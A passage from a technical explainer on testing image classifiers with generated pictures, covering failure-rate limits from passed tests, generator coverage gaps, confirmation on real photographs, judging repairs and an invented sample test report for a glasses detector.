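However, a tester needs to know how common bright borders are among all the generated pictures. In a version with 30% wrong labels, about 1,000 of 2,000 random "no passing" signs met the researchers' criterion for a bright border, compared with about 1,200 of 2,000 from the search. Many bright borders among the failures would therefore mean little on their own. The cluster suggests a cause, which the tester can check by changing only the border's brightness.

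Failures can also be grouped by describing them in words. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, had one model describe misclassified pictures and another generate new pictures from the descriptions. An ImageNet classifier mistook 0.0014% of generated flies for bees, but 0.72% when the prompt put the fly on a flower. It mistook 0.00047% of generated crayfish for chain-link fences, but 1.73% when the prompt put them in a net. Comparing the rates accounts for how common each error is without the flower or net, although the longer prompt may change other things too.

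### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose that a network fails a proportion p of all possible tests of some kind. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. With no failures in 88 tests, the number of faces in Detect's comparison of glasses detectors, the limit is about 3.4%, or one face in 30. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million pictures. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the tester wants 95% confidence in the limits for 20 features at once, each limit rises to about 6/n.

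The formula applies only if the tests are independent. In one of their experiments, Speth and colleagues set all the latent coordinates to zero, turned off the search and ran 8,600 tests without a failure. The formula would give a limit of 0.035%, but the decoder always draws the same picture from the same code and class, so the tests used only 43 different pictures, one for each kind of sign. Likewise, ten small variations of one face are not ten independent tests. A cautious tester would count seeds rather than tests, and only those seeds whose tests kept a clear label. The formula also doesn't apply to a gradient search that finds no failures, because its tests are not a random sample.

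The limit covers only the distribution from which the tests came. The same traffic-sign experiments show how much this matters. As the range of the random codes grew, the failure rate of the same network rose, without any search:

| Range of each coordinate | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 only | 0% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.2% |
| −1 to 1 | 7.9% |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 18.1% |
| −2 to 2 | 32.8% |

Codes far from the centre can decode into unrealistic pictures, which may explain part of the rise. Generated pictures can also be too easy to classify. Wiles and colleagues found that their classifier failed on 0.48% of generated flies and 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. For crayfish, the rates were 0.93% and 18%. They suggest that the generated pictures are more typical than photographs. We could therefore infer almost nothing about the failure rate on photographs of flies from a limit of 0.3% on generated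 ones.

A feature that the generator cannot vary stays untested however large n is. BigGAN seldom generated lemons with leaves, so tests that started from lemons mostly missed a fault involving leaves. Speth and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They planted faults involving features that their autoencoders had already learned, and their autoencoder could not generate usable images for CIFAR-100, a more varied dataset with 100 classes.

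A rough calculation shows how quickly such gaps come to dominate. Let u be the share of real inputs that the generator cannot produce, and suppose that it represents the rest perfectly. The network might fail on every input in the gap, so the limit on its overall failure rate is

(1 − u) · 3/n + u.

If u is 2% and the network passes 1,000 tests, the limit is about 2.3%. A million tests would lower it only to 2.0%. In practice nobody knows u, so the tester should list the missing features and look for real pictures that have them.

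### Whether failures recur on real inputs

Wiles and colleagues checked their findings with 30 pictures from Google Image Search for each query. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets as chain-link fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. These results are consistent with the findings, but the samples are too small to confirm them. If nets made no difference, all four errors would still fall among the crayfish in nets about 6% of the time.

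*3DB* (2021) describes a more controlled check, using computer-rendered scenes instead of latent directions. For each object, the researchers chose five scenes that a classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt them in a real room and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the renderings were uninformative. Metal objects such as a hammer matched less often, perhaps because the renderer didn't reproduce their surfaces well.

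The most direct evidence for learned generators comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that receives the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. To alter an image, they encoded it, changed one or both of these attributes, and decoded it with the rest of the code unchanged. They trained pneumonia classifiers on one group of X-rays and measured how performance changed on altered images and on real images from the other group. They did the same for classifiers of breast density in mammograms, changing only the scanner type.

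| Change | Correlation between generated and real results | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 83% |
| X-ray scanner and recorded sex | 0.95 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | 96% |

Simple changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness and the like did much worse. For the X-ray scanners, the best had a correlation of 0.30.

The correlation of 0.93 is weak evidence that the test can rank classifiers. Performance fell when the classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, and predicting these two directions correctly is enough for a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49. A test that predicted both directions correctly but ranked the nine classifiers within each at random would score about 0.53. The altered X-rays therefore predicted whether performance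 would fall on a new scanner, but there is no sign that they predicted which classifiers' performance would fall most.

On mammograms, the generated images also underestimated the drop in performance. For one scanner, their average error was 0.031 on the performance scale, hardly better than the 0.033 from simply adjusting the image's brightness curve.

Stammel and colleagues trained their generator on images from the target scanners. The method therefore suits a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few with diagnoses. It cannot predict the effect of a scanner whose images were not in the generator's training data.

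When real examples are hard to find, generated failures can help with the search. *DASH* (2025) describes a method for finding real pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. The method generates pictures that mislead the model, then searches for similar ones in ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. It keeps the real pictures in which the model reports the object but a separate object detector does not. Someone testing castles could use the same approach to find photographs of castles in sunshine. A person should still check the labels, since the detector can be wrong.

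### Judging a repair

A developer may retrain a network on its failures and then test it on more pictures from the same generator. Detect's repaired glasses classifier got its perfect score this way. Such a network may have learned to handle that generator's pictures but still have the original fault.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) showed in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* how far a classifier's results on generated and real pictures can diverge. They used four recent image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears. A network could tell the generated pictures from the real ones almost perfectly. The researchers then trained classifiers with correct labels on the generated pictures and reversed labels on the real ones. One classifier had an error rate of 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones.

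Normal training would almost never produce such a classifier. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures on generated pictures in the ordinary way, their errors on generated and real pictures were correlated, with an r² of up to 0.92. Generated tests are therefore useful for a first look at a repair. But a repair trains the network on the same kind of picture that the tests contain, so the final judgement should use pictures from another source, preferably real photographs.

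For the castles, this could mean 200 photographs of castles in sunshine and 200 of palaces under cloud, from a collection not used in training. The developer runs the old and new networks on these photographs and counts how many errors the new network fixes and how many it introduces. If such photographs are too rare, images from a different type of generator are the next best choice. The developer should also repeat the tests of other features, because a network that no longer uses the sky may start to rely on the lawn.

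### A model test report

The invented report below is for a glasses detector. The tester thickened the eyebrows on faces without glasses, using the second eyebrow channel from the earlier leakage table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generator | StyleGAN2, trained on a separate collection of faces |
| Feature and range | Eyebrow thickness, raised by one standard deviation |
| Expected result | The detector still answers "no glasses" |
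| Leakage, in standard deviations | Glasses 0.05, smile 0.08, lighting 0.30; with new noise only, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 |
| Tests | 1,000 random seeds that the detector labelled correctly, one test each, no search |
| Valid tests | 950 that people still saw as clear faces without glasses |
| Failures | 30 of 950, or 3.2% (95% interval 2.2% to 4.5%) |
| Check on leakage | Changing only the lighting, by the same 0.30, caused 2 failures in 950 valid tests |
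| Confirmation on real inputs | False reports of glasses on 18 of 300 people with thick eyebrows and 6 of 300 with thin ones, in similar lighting |
| Not tested | Children, hats and faces in profile, which the generator seldom draws |
| Finding | Thick eyebrows sometimes cause the detector to report glasses; lighting explains little of this |

If there had been no failures, we could conclude with 95% confidence that thickening the eyebrows by this amount changes the answer on less than about 0.3% of faces like those the generator produces. The photographs would need a separate limit on the error rate, which would be 1% if there were no errors on the 300 people with thick eyebrows.
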